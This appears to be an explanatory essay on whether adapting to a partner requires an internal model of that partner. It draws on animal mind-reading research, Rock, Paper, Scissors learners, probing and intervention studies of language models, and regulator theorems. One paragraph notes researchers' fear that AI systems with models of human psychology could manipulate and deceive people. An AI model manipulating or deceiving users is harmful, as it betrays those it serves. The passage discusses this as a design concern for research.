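# Does adapting to a partner require a model of that partner?

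## What it means to adapt to a partner and what it means to model one

People, animals and artificial agents adapt their behavior to their partners. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about what this requires, and in particular about whether an agent needs an internal model of its partner.

A camera shop assistant gives a long, plain explanation to a customer who asks what "aperture" means, and a one-sentence answer to a customer who asks about sensor read-out speed. She may have worked out that the first customer is a beginner, kept that in mind, and chosen her words to fit. Or she may have learned from experience that certain words call for longer answers, so she replies without thinking about what the customer knows. Both explanations fit everything she does in ordinary conversations.

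The philosopher Emma Borg illustrates the same choice with a woman called Jill, who stands at a tap in running clothes, red-faced and breathless, filling a glass. An onlooker might infer that Jill is thirsty and so predict that she will drink. Or the onlooker might predict this directly from her clothes, her face and the glass, which Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, calls smart behaviour-reading. A behaviour-reader can generalise, draw inferences and store a great deal about what people do in which settings, so evidence that an agent is clever does not show whether it reads minds or only behaviour. Evidence that it relies on visible cues does not show this either, because mind-readers rely on them too. Mind-reading is not telepathy, as Whiten (1996) points out in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, and an onlooker who attributes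 thirst to Jill also has to infer it from her face and clothes.

### Definitions, and an ambiguous word

The partner is the other agent in an interaction, whether teammate, opponent, listener, user or onlooker. Adaptive behaviour is behaviour that differs between partners, or changes as a partner changes, in a way that serves the agent's goal. An assistant who loses her voice in front of famous customers treats them differently, but this isn't adaptive because it doesn't help her sell cameras. The definition covers only behaviour, so the assistant in the earlier example meets it whichever explanation of her behaviour is true.

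A policy is the rule, written by a programmer or learned from experience, that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. The dispute is about what the policy contains. A context-conditioned heuristic is a learned link from a cue in the situation to a response, with no intermediate state that represents the partner's mind. For example, the assistant might have learned to talk for longer when a customer asks "what's aperture?" Implicit partner information is information about the partner that is spread through a policy or its memory and has no distinct state of its own. The assistant may remember the whole conversation, and the conversation may show that the customer is a beginner, even though no distinct state in the assistant's head represents the customer as one.

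A separable partner model is like that note. It is an internal state that carries information about the partner, guides several different behaviours, and could be changed on its own. If someone changed the note from "beginner" to "expert", the assistant's vocabulary, recommendations and offers of help would all change, but her memory of the prices would not.

Computer scientists often draw the line in a different place. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or current goal. An agent models another explicitly if it contains such a function, and implicitly if some other structure in it encodes aspects of the other agent. One of the survey's examples of implicit modelling is a program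 that learns which of several ready-made strategies to follow, each of which may be the best reply to one sort of opponent. The program never predicts anything about the opponent, but its choice of strategy reflects whom it is facing, and programs of this kind have done well in variants of poker. According to the survey, explicit models have the practical advantages that different planning algorithms can share them and people can inspect them more easily. Implicit modelling combines prediction with planning, and the two may work better together than separately.

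A partner model can be called explicit because engineers designed a module to predict the partner. But people also call a representation explicit when a network trained only to do well at some task develops a distinct state for its partner. A system can have an explicit model in one sense without having one in the other. A network with no module for predicting its partner may still develop a separable partner model during training, and an engineer can add a module whose predictions are excellent but ignored by the rest of the system. It is clearer to use "explicit" for the designed module and "separable" for the learned state.

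### Twelve links or seven

The primatologist Andrew Whiten proposed a criterion for telling the assistant's two possible minds apart. It uses the idea of an intervening variable, a single internal state that many cues affect and that influences many responses. Heyes (2014) explains the standard example, thirst, in *Animal mindreading*. Dry food, saline injections and hours without water all make a rat press a lever faster for fluid, drink more of it and tolerate more quinine in it. A psychologist could record nine separate connections between these causes and effects, but it is simpler to suppose that the causes all increase thirst and that thirst produces the effects. Whiten suggested that a mind-reading animal interprets other animals in the same way, by treating a single internal state as the link between many causes and many effects. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), who applied this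 test to ravens in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, describe this as grouping varied causes and effects under a common internal code.

In the camera shop, suppose four cues mark a customer as a beginner: he asks what aperture means, holds the camera by its lens, reads only the price label, or says this is his first camera. The assistant has three responses: she explains at length, suggests a simpler model, or offers to set the camera up. If each cue connects directly to each response, she needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If each cue instead connects to one state, "beginner", and that state connects to each response, she needs 4 + 3 = 7.

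Suppose she now learns a fifth cue, that beginners ask whether the camera takes film. She has to learn three new connections if she uses direct links, but only one, from the question to "beginner", if she uses the single state. All three responses then follow because "beginner" is already linked to them.

Linking *m* cues directly to *n* responses takes *m* × *n* links, while connecting them through an intervening variable takes *m* + *n*. With two cues and two responses, both arrangements need four links. With only one response, the intervening variable adds one link. An experimenter who records a single behaviour is therefore studying the case where an intervening variable is least useful.

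Economy alone does not show whether an agent has an intervening variable. Whiten argued that models with such a variable are "more economical of representational resources", but Clatterbuck's *Using causal models to think about mindreading* observes that considerations of this sort provide no way to test for it. Appeals to economy also conflict. Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* shows that defenders and sceptics of ape mind-reading each claim the simpler theory. Defenders count rules, and argue that one concept of seeing replaces a cluster of them. Sceptics argue that a mind-reader needs more kinds of representation, because it must represent mental states as well as all the behaviour that a behaviour-reader represents.

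The question is testable because the two wirings respond differently to change. We can teach the assistant about the film question in a setting where only the length of her explanation matters, then watch her other behaviour. If she has direct links, she will have learned only to talk for longer. If she has the single state, she should also suggest a simpler model and offer to set it up, the first time the chance arises.

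*Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) examines another prediction, derived by the philosopher Elliott Sober. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food from a human competitor preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober proposed giving the same animals both tasks close together. If a single internal state causes both choices, an animal that chooses the right tunnel should be more likely to choose the right trapdoor, even after controlling for what it can see and hear. If the animal has separate habits for tunnels and trapdoors, success at one task should not predict success at the other after the same controls.

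Andrews objects that the unifying state need not be about minds. A chimpanzee might sort situations by whether the competitor would detect it, and detection doesn't require a mind, since even litmus paper can do it. Such an animal would produce the correlated scores with no idea that anyone sees or hears anything. This is a strong objection to the claim that the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to use them to predict or influence behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the chimpanzee has a separable partner model, since "he would detect me" is a state about the partner whether or not it is a thought about his mind. The intervening-variable criterion is good evidence about an agent's internal structure, but it doesn't settle what the intervening state means to the agent.

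### Three tests

One test is whether an investigator can read the information out. For a neural network, the usual tool is a probe, a classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a partner's skill, from the network's internal activity. The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough classifier could infer the property itself. For example, a sales chatbot keeps the whole conversation in memory, and such a classifier could work out from the raw words that the customer is a beginner, even if the chatbot had not. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) limits the read-out to a set of simple functions, fixed in advance, to rule out trivial successes.

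A high probe score does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that internal activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) presents a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no causal role. A low score is not decisive either, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect. Even if the network does use the information, a high score does not distinguish a separable partner model from implicit partner information, because a probe can detect both.

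A causal intervention is a more direct test. The researcher changes an internal state while keeping the input fixed, and checks whether the behaviour changes. For example, the researcher could keep the chatbot's conversation the same, overwrite "beginner" with "expert" in its internal state, and check whether its answers get shorter. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses a version called an interchange intervention. The network processes two different inputs, and the researcher copies an internal state from one run into the other. If the hypothesis about that state is correct, the output should change in the way it predicts.

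Some philosophical accounts build this test into their definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that a state represents a thing only if it carries usable information about that thing and the system uses the information in its behaviour, so that corrupting the information degrades or alters what the system does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists a further condition, that the state can misrepresent. This condition helps distinguish a single model of the partner from a set of separate heuristics. If the assistant has a single state for "beginner" and wrongly applies it to a professional photographer, he will get the lecture, the simple camera and the offer of help, all wrong in the same direction. Separate heuristics could produce the same pattern of errors, but they would be less likely to.

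Interventions also have weaknesses. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for signs that language models anticipate events in the stories they write, mentions doubts about how effective, faithful and selective such edits are. An edit may have no effect, or it may change much more than its target. If an edit makes the chatbot terse with everybody, the researcher has found a control for length rather than a model of the partner. The definition of a separable partner model therefore requires effects on several different behaviours. If one edit led to shorter answers, harder words and a more advanced camera, the result would be much harder to explain as a change in length alone.

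Researchers can seldom edit the inside of a bird or a person in this way, so work on living creatures relies on transfer tests, which put the agent in a situation for which it has no ready-made response and check whether it still acts correctly. Whiten describes an example in his chapter of Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000). A chimpanzee called Panzee watched one person lock food in one of two boxes and hang the key on its usual hook. A helper who had seen none of this then came in, and Panzee pointed to the right box. On ten trials mixed in with the ordinary ones, the helper locked the food away himself and left, and the other person moved the key while he was gone, so the helper knew which box to open but not where the key was. Panzee pointed to the key on the first of these trials and on the next eight. When the helper had moved the key himself, she indicated only the box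 in all but two trials, so she was not simply pointing at any key that had moved.

Panzee's performance is impressive, but it does not rule out a heuristic. She had spent years among people, and the rule "point to whatever moved while the helper was out" would have worked well for her. Whiten himself says that she must have relied on observable facts such as the helper's absence.

Heyes generalizes the difficulty with an imaginary chimpanzee, Arthur. Arthur has learned to hang back from a feeding spot when a dominant rival has hidden food there or watched someone else hide it. One day he sees the rival watching a third animal that keeps glancing at the spot. Arthur has never lost food after seeing this cue, yet he hangs back. He may have inferred from the new cue that his rival knows about the food, but learned associations could also explain his response. Glancing at a place may resemble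 hiding food there closely enough to trigger the same response. Or Arthur may have seen glancing and hiding together so often that either one now brings the other to mind and triggers the learned response. Rats form indirect associations of this second kind in the laboratory.

Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, since it can happen with or without a model of the partner. In the camera shop, the assistant still had to learn one link, between the fifth cue (asking about film) and being a beginner. Until she learns it, she will not recognize a beginner who asks about film, however good her model of beginners is.

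### Behaviour, traits and beliefs

Agents that model their partners can model different things about them. A model of behaviour predicts what the partner will do next, for example that the customer is about to ask the price. A model of traits represents more lasting characteristics, such as being a beginner or impatient. A model of beliefs represents what the partner thinks is true, including mistakes. If the assistant knows the customer believes that more megapixels always mean better pictures, the assistant can predict which wrong camera he will choose, and can correct him or take advantage of him.

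An agent can track what its partner knows without being able to represent its partner's false beliefs, so knowledge is hard to class with either traits or beliefs. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, work out when this would be the best strategy. In their model, an observer must predict which of several boxes an actor will search for an item. The relevant facts, X, are whether the actor saw the item go in, whether it may have moved afterwards without the actor noticing, and which box it first went into. The observer compresses X into an internal state Z and uses Z to predict the actor's choice, Y. It also knows the item's true location, S, which it would want to know anyway. The best Z maximises I(Y; Z | S), the information that Z adds about the choice once S is known, subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C, where C is the observer's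 processing capacity.

When C is small, the best Z under a fair range of conditions contains no information about the original box and has only two values, "knowledgeable" and "ignorant". The observer expects a knowledgeable actor to go to the item and an ignorant one to pick a box at random. Suppose there are three boxes, and the item moves from box 1 to box 2 while the actor isn't looking. The observer classes the actor as ignorant and gives each box a one-in-three chance, although the actor will usually go to box 1. Observers with more capacity represent "he thinks it is in box 1" and predict this correctly. Young children and non-human primates tend to make mistakes in the same cases as the two-valued observer.

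So an agent may have a real internal state about its partner, which it uses to get from cues to predictions, and still be unable to represent the partner's false beliefs. Such an agent could notice that someone was uninformed, but could not represent what that person falsely believed after being lied to.

These differences matter in practice for AI. Some researchers have proposed building advanced systems without models of human psychology or preferences, largely because they fear that a system with such models would be good at manipulating and deceiving people. It is unclear what the proposal would exclude. Engineers can leave out a module that predicts the user, but a network may develop a separable state for the user anyway. If they found and removed that state, the system might still have heuristics that fit its words to the reader. If they removed those heuristics too, the system could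 no longer explain aperture differently to a beginner and a professional.

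## Rock, Paper, Scissors: adapting without predicting, and predicting without adapting

A player who always chooses Rock is about as simple as a partner can be. In 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors, with a point for a win, nothing for a draw and a point off for a loss, anyone facing this player should soon start to choose Paper and win. Two short programs can learn to do this, but only one of them represents the opponent in any way.

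The first is a value learner, which stores one number for each of its own moves, all starting at zero. Each round it plays the move with the highest number, picking at random among ties, and then shifts that number halfway towards the points it just received. Suppose it happens to try Scissors first and Rock second.

| Round | Learner plays | Points | Value of Rock | Value of Paper | Value of Scissors |
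|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scissors | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Paper | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Paper | +1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.5 |

It plays Paper for the rest of the game and finishes with 97 points. Its behaviour is adaptive, because it would have settled on Rock against someone who always chose Scissors. But it doesn't record the opponent's moves or predict the next one.

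The second program is a counter. It keeps a tally of the opponent's moves and has a payoff table listing what each pair of moves earns. Each round it plays the move that would earn the most on average if the opponent's next move followed the proportions in the tally. Game theorists call this fictitious play. After one round the tally shows a single Rock, so the counter plays Paper from round 2 onwards.

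From round 3 the two programs play identically. Suppose that after round 50 the organisers reverse the rules, so that Scissors beats Rock, Rock beats Paper and Paper beats Scissors, and they give both programs the new payoff table. The counter combines its existing tally with the new table and plays Scissors at once. The value learner can't use a payoff table, so it plays Paper and loses, and Paper's value drops from almost 1 to just below 0. Rock now has the highest value, so the learner plays Rock and draws. The draw leaves Rock's value at 0, so the learner keeps playing Rock and drawing until the end. Because it lost with Scissors once, in round 1, it never tries the only move that would now win. Designers usually make such learners try a random move now and then. If this one did so every tenth round, it would take about 30 rounds, on average, to try Scissors.

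The counter's tally is a separable partner model. It carries information about the opponent, and an experimenter could alter it without changing the payoff table. The program could also use it to bet on the opponent's next move or advise a teammate playing under different rules. While the rules stay the same and the program only has to play, it uses the tally only to choose its moves, which the value learner does without a tally.

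A partner model doesn't always make a player adapt faster. Suppose the rules stay fixed and the opponent switches to Scissors after round 50. The value learner loses once, then switches to Rock and wins from then on. The counter has 50 Rocks in its tally, so it keeps playing Paper and losing for at least 25 rounds. It would recover sooner if it gave recent moves more weight. If the organisers reversed the rules without telling anyone, the counter would lose every remaining round while predicting the opponent perfectly.

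### Is the table of values a model?

In Albrecht and Stone's broad sense of implicit modelling, the value learner does model its opponent. Paper's value rose because the opponent plays Rock, so a probe, or a person who knew the rules, could infer from the three values that the opponent always plays Rock.

The learner would have ended up with the same three numbers if it had been choosing between three slot machines, one that always gave a point, one that gave nothing and one that took a point. The numbers record what each move has earned, which depends only partly on the opponent. No change to them could represent "the opponent now plays Scissors" rather than "the rules have changed". The learner therefore has implicit partner information but no separable partner model.

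The counter's tally is a modest model too, but of behaviour, with no theory of mind involved. It would be the same if a machine had printed the word "Rock" 50 times.

### Prediction error and regret

Some language models have failed at Rock, Paper, Scissors while predicting the opponent almost perfectly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models are broken because they measure only prediction. They propose measuring prediction and adaptation separately.

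They call the ability to predict a partner *literal theory of mind*. They measure its loss over *T* rounds as D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T)), the distance D between the partner's actions a and the predicted actions â. The function φ can translate actions into something more abstract, such as goals or beliefs. In their experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged, and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

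*Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to the partner. It is measured by regret, the sum over all rounds of r*ₜ − rₜ, where rₜ is the reward the agent received in round *t* and r*ₜ is the reward that the best response to this partner would have earned. The value learner in the example has a regret of 3 points, or 0.03 a round. By this measure it has excellent functional theory of mind, even though it consists of only three numbers. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points a round, so its regret averages 1 a round.

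In each game, the opponent repeated a single move for 100 rounds. Every round, the language model received the rules and the history so far, and the experimenters used the move it gave the highest probability. To test prediction, they used a separate prompt containing a record of the game that ended just before the opponent's latest move. They also calculated the regret of a player that chose the best reply to the model's predictions.

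| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had followed the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B correctly predicted the opponent's move about 97% of the time but played little better than chance. To make a prediction, the model had to continue a repetitive text, which its training had prepared it to do, but nothing forced it to use that prediction when choosing its own move.

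The tabular learner's row combines two programs. The program that played was similar to the value learner above, but kept a separate set of values for each pair of moves in the previous round. The predictions came from a tally that the learner didn't use to choose its moves. A player using that tally and the correct payoff table would have had less than half the learner's regret, but it would have known the payoffs from the start, while the learner had to discover them.

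Choosing all three moves equally often, as Llama-2 does, is the equilibrium strategy for Rock, Paper, Scissors, and no opponent can exploit it. A game theorist might defend Llama-2 on those grounds. Riemer and colleagues answer that the strategy protects against the worst possible opponent but scores about a point a round less than it could against the actual one. They are right when the goal is to measure adaptation, because a player that treats every opponent alike isn't adapting, even if its strategy is sensible.

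Supplying predictions lowered regret, but the models still did not make full use of them. Mixtral's regret was 0.881 when the experimenters asked it for its next move instead of comparing the probabilities it gave to the three moves. Adding its own predictions, which were 92% accurate, to the prompt lowered this to 0.643. A player that always acted on those predictions would have had a regret of 0.119. A later model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.238 when it was told the opponent's actual next move. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward lowered this to 0.153, and also removing the payoff table from the prompt lowered it to 0.103. Riemer and colleagues found the history of past rounds vital, however. Llama-3 seems to have relied on which moves had earned rewards and made little use of the payoff table, which is closer to how the value learner plays than to how the counter does.

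The last row shows the opposite combination. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons in writing before it answers, played better than the tabular learner but predicted only 63.7% of the moves. It answered the prediction question separately and may have worked out the opponent's habit while reasoning about its own move, so it is unclear whether it adapted without predicting. Its advantage did not extend to a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depended on the model's own. There its regret was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the tabular learner.

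### Newer models

Most of those models are several generations old, and later ones no longer play at random against a predictable opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play 300-round games against 15 programs with exploitable habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the programs that followed fixed patterns, and found the patterns sooner. A smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

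The same researchers ran an automated search for short programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple programs, for people and language models alike, combined a table of values with a tally of the opponent's moves. The tally for people recorded only how often the opponent made each move, while the one for Gemini recorded which move tended to follow which. So the best description of a good player may combine both of the programs above. The researchers present these programs as hypotheses about what the players do, and a close fit to a player's choices doesn't prove that the player works that way.

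The best-fitting of several explanations can still fit poorly. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, against an employer who decides whether to inspect. Of their candidate explanations, a value learner that ignores the opponent best fitted DeepSeek's choices, but DeepSeek worked on only 1.4% of days, while the fitted learner, left to play by itself, worked on 66%. When they asked DeepSeek to predict the employer before each choice, fictitious play fitted best. Because the value learner had fitted so poorly, this change is weak evidence that DeepSeek switched from the first program to the second. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict raised its earnings by more than 50%, although its predictions were right less than half the time.

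With GPT-5.4, the main difficulty seems to have shifted from using information about an opponent to inferring it. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested models in a two-choice game of hide-and-seek against programs whose expectations the researchers could read exactly. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 96.3% when it was given the correct one. Llama-3 did not have similar success with supplied information. Xie and colleagues point out that a simple rule linking the supplied number to a choice would produce the same improvement, so the result does not show how GPT-5.4 represents an opponent. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. Its scores improved, but on six recorded matches its forecasts of the opponent were less accurate than a constant forecast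 of 50%.

A model can also recognise a strategy but fail to carry out its rule, or the reverse. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models read records of up to 1,000 rounds and named each player's strategy. Longer records did not make them more accurate and often made them less so, although a standard statistical method identified every strategy from the same records. Even after naming the strategy correctly, GPT-5 gave the right next move only 89.5% of the time. In other cases, models followed the correct rule after misidentifying the player.

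These studies all examine behaviour, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks inside three open models as they play repeated two-choice games. Probes could read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity, and in about 95% of games the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. This resembles Llama-2's failure, except that here the prediction was found inside the model. However, a probe given only the raw history did nearly as well, so the internal estimate may be little more than a tally. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards a different opponent's strategy, the model's choices moved closer to the right ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the information affects play only weakly. For GPT-5.4 mini, the paper reports that the gap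 between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two choices but returned in games with three.

Reasoning in writing may strengthen the link. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition interrupted a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 after each sentence of its reasoning in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to check which opponent type and which move it rated most likely. Shifts in its estimate of the opponent tended to come before shifts in its choice of move. Yet it identified a randomly playing opponent only 26% of the time while giving the best move a probability of 0.87, because defecting is the best reply to random play and the model also tends to defect when uncertain.

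### The argument from equal expressiveness

Riemer and colleagues think it makes no practical difference whether an agent that adapts has a model of its partner. They argue that requiring a model would make sense only if having one let agents behave in ways they otherwise could not. But in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, model-based and model-free methods can express the same policies. In their view, an ability should therefore be defined by the problem it solves.

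The premise is true. A long enough list of moves, with one entry for every possible history, could do whatever the counter does. The argument works well as a reason for testing language models by how they play.

It is a much weaker reason to ignore what is inside them. Each round has nine possible pairs of moves, so before round 100 there are 9⁹⁹ possible histories, or about 3 × 10⁹⁴. The counter needs only a tally of three numbers and a payoff table with nine entries. A neural network would compress the list enormously, but sometimes compression is not enough. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves that for some environments, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can be small if it represents the rules but must be exponentially large if it represents the values of the best actions. *On the Expressivity of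 Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) shows that the best policy can also be far more complex than the environment, so that a network of limited size does better by planning with a model. Both results concern models of environments in general. Neither shows that partners are usually like this, and against an opponent who always plays Rock, the rule "play Paper" is simpler than any model.

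Equal expressiveness also doesn't determine what an agent will learn from limited experience. Suppose there are three opponents, each with one favourite move, and two sets of rules, ordinary and reversed. A network that sees the rules and the history is trained on five of the six combinations. It could learn five separate responses, or it could learn to identify the opponent and then apply the rules, as the counter does. The network can express both policies, and both would have the same regret on the five training combinations, but only the second can be relied on to get the sixth right. Experiments and theorems are needed to find out whether training with varied partners favours the second policy and whether a general enough agent must contain a model.

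## What the theorems on regulators and world models prove

If succeeding with partners required a model of them, we could tell that an agent had one from its record of success, without looking inside it. Mathematicians and engineers have proved several theorems that seem to justify this inference, because they show that any agent that performs well must have a model, whatever it is made of. But "model" means very different things in different theorems.

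### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The best-known claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a regulator must make models, and that a brain must therefore model its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper and notes that people still dispute whether their paper shows what its title claims.

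A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes under control, such as a thermostat or a hunter who swings his gun to follow a pheasant. The regulator's behavior and the system's behavior together determine the outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied.

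Conant and Ashby's proof is easiest to follow with a Rock, Paper, Scissors player who sees the opponent's hand before choosing. Suppose that when he sees Rock, he sometimes plays Paper and wins, and sometimes plays Rock and draws. He could make the outcomes less varied by always going for whichever of these results is more common overall. An optimal player, whose outcomes vary as little as possible, must therefore get the same result every time he sees Rock. In some games two different moves would give that same result, and he could alternate between them without making the outcomes more varied. Conant and Ashby remove this alternation as needless complexity. This leaves a rule that gives one response to each thing the system, here the opponent, can do, and they call this mapping a model.

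This result is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but describe these as "all unnecessarily complex". The mathematician John Baez pointed out this gap in a 2016 blog post, and *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) identifies others. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct it. A regulator could count as a model even if it only copied that state to its output, or ignored it. For example, in a game where a player can sit out a round and take a draw, a player who always sat out would get the same outcome every time and would therefore be a "model" of every opponent. Entropy measures only how varied the outcomes are, so a player who saw the opponent's hand and always chose the losing move would also qualify.

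Wentworth repairs the proof so that the regulator receives only evidence about the system. Even then, the proof shows that a regulator without needless noise behaves exactly as if it worked out the system's state and then chose a response, though it need not actually do so.

He also proves a stronger result under stronger conditions. Suppose a player watches an opponent for 50 rounds, writes herself a note and forgets everything else. She learns which game she will play against him only after writing the note, which must be as short as possible while still letting her play as well as her evidence allows. If the game can only be Rock, Paper, Scissors, "mostly Rock" is enough, since she should play Paper whether he chooses Rock 60% or 70% of the time. But if she may be offered bets on his next move at any odds, she should accept some bets at 70% that she should refuse at 60%, so her note has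 to distinguish the two. Wentworth shows that when the possible games are varied enough that any two different estimates would require different play in at least one game, the shortest adequate note contains only the probabilities she should assign to the possible states of the system.

A note like that looks a lot like a partner model. But the result requires an agent that plays perfectly and stores no more than it needs, and no brain or neural network does either.

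### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what having a model means. It describes the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent's internal state x determines its action, r(x). The environment, in state y, receives this action, moves to a new state and sends back a signal, s. The agent then moves to a new state, u(x, s), and the cycle repeats. At any moment, the pair (x, y) describes the whole system.

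An observer chooses a good set, G, of pairs that count as success. For a thermostat, G might contain all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, R, that contains at least one pair, lies inside G, and is closed. Closed means that a system in R stays in R, so a system that starts there always succeeds.

For each internal state x, let ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R} be the set of environment states that R pairs with x. The observer can now treat an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of these states. Suppose someone held this belief, knew what action the agent took and saw the signal. They could rule out some of the states and work out where the others led. The set attributed to the agent's next internal state must include every environment state that is still possible after this reasoning. It can include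 extra ones, so the agent may forget things, but it may not rule anything out without evidence.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because R and the beliefs contain the same information. A pair (x, y) is in R exactly when the beliefs for agent state x include environment state y as a possibility. If (x, y) is in R, the next pair must be too, so the environment's new state is one of the possibilities for the agent's new state.

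The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this, though the example is not in the paper. Two players each cooperate or defect, and a player is exploited if he cooperates while his partner defects. Suppose the partner is either a cooperator, who always cooperates, or a defector, who always defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it needs two internal states. It cooperates in state 1 and defects in state 2.

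| Tit-for-tat's state | Partner | Tit-for-tat's move | Partner's move | Tit-for-tat's next state | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperator | cooperate | cooperate | 1 | no |
| 1 | defector | cooperate | defect | 2 | yes |
| 2 | cooperator | defect | cooperate | 1 | no |
| 2 | defector | defect | defect | 2 | no |

The good set is the three rows in which tit-for-tat is not exploited. A defector exploits it in the first round, so the analysis starts from the second, when tit-for-tat's state matches its partner. The pairs (1, cooperator) and (2, defector) then form a regulating set, because both are in the good set and the table shows that each leads back to itself. By the definition of ψ, an observer can read state 1 as "my partner is a cooperator" and state 2 as "my partner is a defector".

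The observer could also add the pair (2, cooperator) to the regulating set, because it is in the good set and leads to (1, cooperator). State 2 would then mean "my partner could be either". Both readings satisfy the definitions, and nothing inside tit-for-tat makes one of them correct.

A player who always defects is never exploited either, and he needs only one state. If the regulating set covers both kinds of partner, an observer can interpret this state only as a belief that the partner could be either kind, and that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such interpretations trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which successfully holds a door open and therefore, by their theorem, has a model of its environment. They contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue.

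Harder tasks allow fewer trivial beliefs. If the good set also requires the player to cooperate with cooperators, a player who always defects fails. Any player who succeeds with both kinds of partner must have one state that an observer can interpret only as "cooperator" and another that can be interpreted only as "defector". But these states may only record the partner's last move, so the theorem does not distinguish a partner model from the heuristic of copying that move.

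Virgo and colleagues accept that models, in their sense, depend on the observer as much as on the agent. They connect their work to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we make sense of a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They add that the interpretation isn't arbitrary, because it has to fit the system's real behaviour. But more than one interpretation can fit. An observer could read the value learner's three numbers as beliefs about an opponent or about slot machines. The theorem also applies to doorstops, so it can't settle a dispute about what is inside an agent.

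### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that depends much less on the observer. Anyone can recover the actual rules of a sufficiently general agent's environment by watching how the agent responds to different goals.

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, where each action changes the state with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals with several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and either-or goals. The depth, *n*, is the largest number of steps in a goal. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. This limits the agent's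 regret. They assume nothing about how the agent was trained or built.

Suppose the environment includes a clerk who grants 30% of the requests he receives, at random. An investigator wants to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. She tells the agent to raise one hand and then make ten requests. If it raises its left hand, it succeeds if the clerk grants at most *k* of them, and if it raises its right hand, it succeeds if he grants more than *k*. The agent must choose a hand before it makes any requests, so its choice shows which result it thinks more likely.

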